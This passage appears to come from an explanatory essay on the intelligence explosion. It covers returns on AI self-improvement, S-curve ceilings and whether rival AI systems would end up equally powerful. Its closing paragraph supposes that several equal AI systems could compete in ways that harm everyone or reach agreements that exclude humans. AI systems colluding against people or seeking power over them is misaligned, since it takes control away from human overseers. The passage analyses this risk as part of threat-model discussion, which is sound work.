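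The argument shows that a feedback loop alone isn't enough, and the same is true in the models in this section. But one link in the scientific loop is weak, because a discovery in physics doesn't double the number of physicists, whereas doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Slow progress by a human workforce is compatible with r below or above 1. Linear progress in physics is also hard to define, because there is no agreed unit for a discovery.

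In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, treated this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He drew on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the difference evolved in a few million years, a short time compared with the history of animal life. If returns to better brains had diminished sharply at that level, it is hard to see why natural selection would have kept favouring larger ones, which use a lot of energy.

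This is good evidence against a ceiling just below human intelligence. It is weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, because early humans didn't redesign their own brains. Natural selection did, and it didn't become more effective as brains grew. Brain size also followed an S-curve. Its growth eventually stopped, perhaps because larger brains needed more energy or made childbirth harder, though an AI would face different limits.

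Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti expected AI to slow down before it got that far. *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012) argued that the recent history of AI and neuroscience gave little reason to expect a leap past human-like intelligence, and that the trend seemed to point the other way. That same year, the image-recognition network AlexNet helped to start the rise of deep learning, so their reading of the trend was soon out of date. Modis relies on the more general point that growth in a limited niche always reaches a ceiling. Ord and the Forethought researchers accept this too, but they disagree with Modis about how much progress could come before the ceiling.

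### Would many AIs end up equally powerful?

A ceiling might also affect how power is divided. If every developer faces diminishing returns, the leader slows down first and the others catch up. Many AI systems would then have similar abilities. None could overpower the rest, so they would have to trade and make agreements, perhaps with people as well. Defences would also have time to improve as new kinds of attack appeared.

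The usual reply is that S-curves come in series. Consider two developers who follow the same path six months apart. While efficiency doubles every two months, the leader's software is eight times as efficient as the follower's, but this gap nearly disappears as both approach the ceiling. The leader may then find the next paradigm first. If each paradigm quickly multiplies efficiency by ten and a new one arrives every year, the follower is level with the leader about half the time. If a new one arrives every two months, the leader is always three paradigms ahead, with software a thousand times as efficient.

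The argument for equality therefore holds only if plateaus last longer than rivals take to catch up. Ord expects self-improvement to favour a single winner, because a lead of a few months would be worth more when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues share the concern but note that new methods may spread between developers quickly enough to preserve some balance. Copying can be much faster than discovery, particularly if researchers change jobs or companies publish their methods.

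Even a lasting balance between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. Several equally strong systems could compete in ways that harm everyone else, or reach agreements that exclude humans. And if the systems were equal because they had all reached the same ceiling, that ceiling could still be far above human ability.
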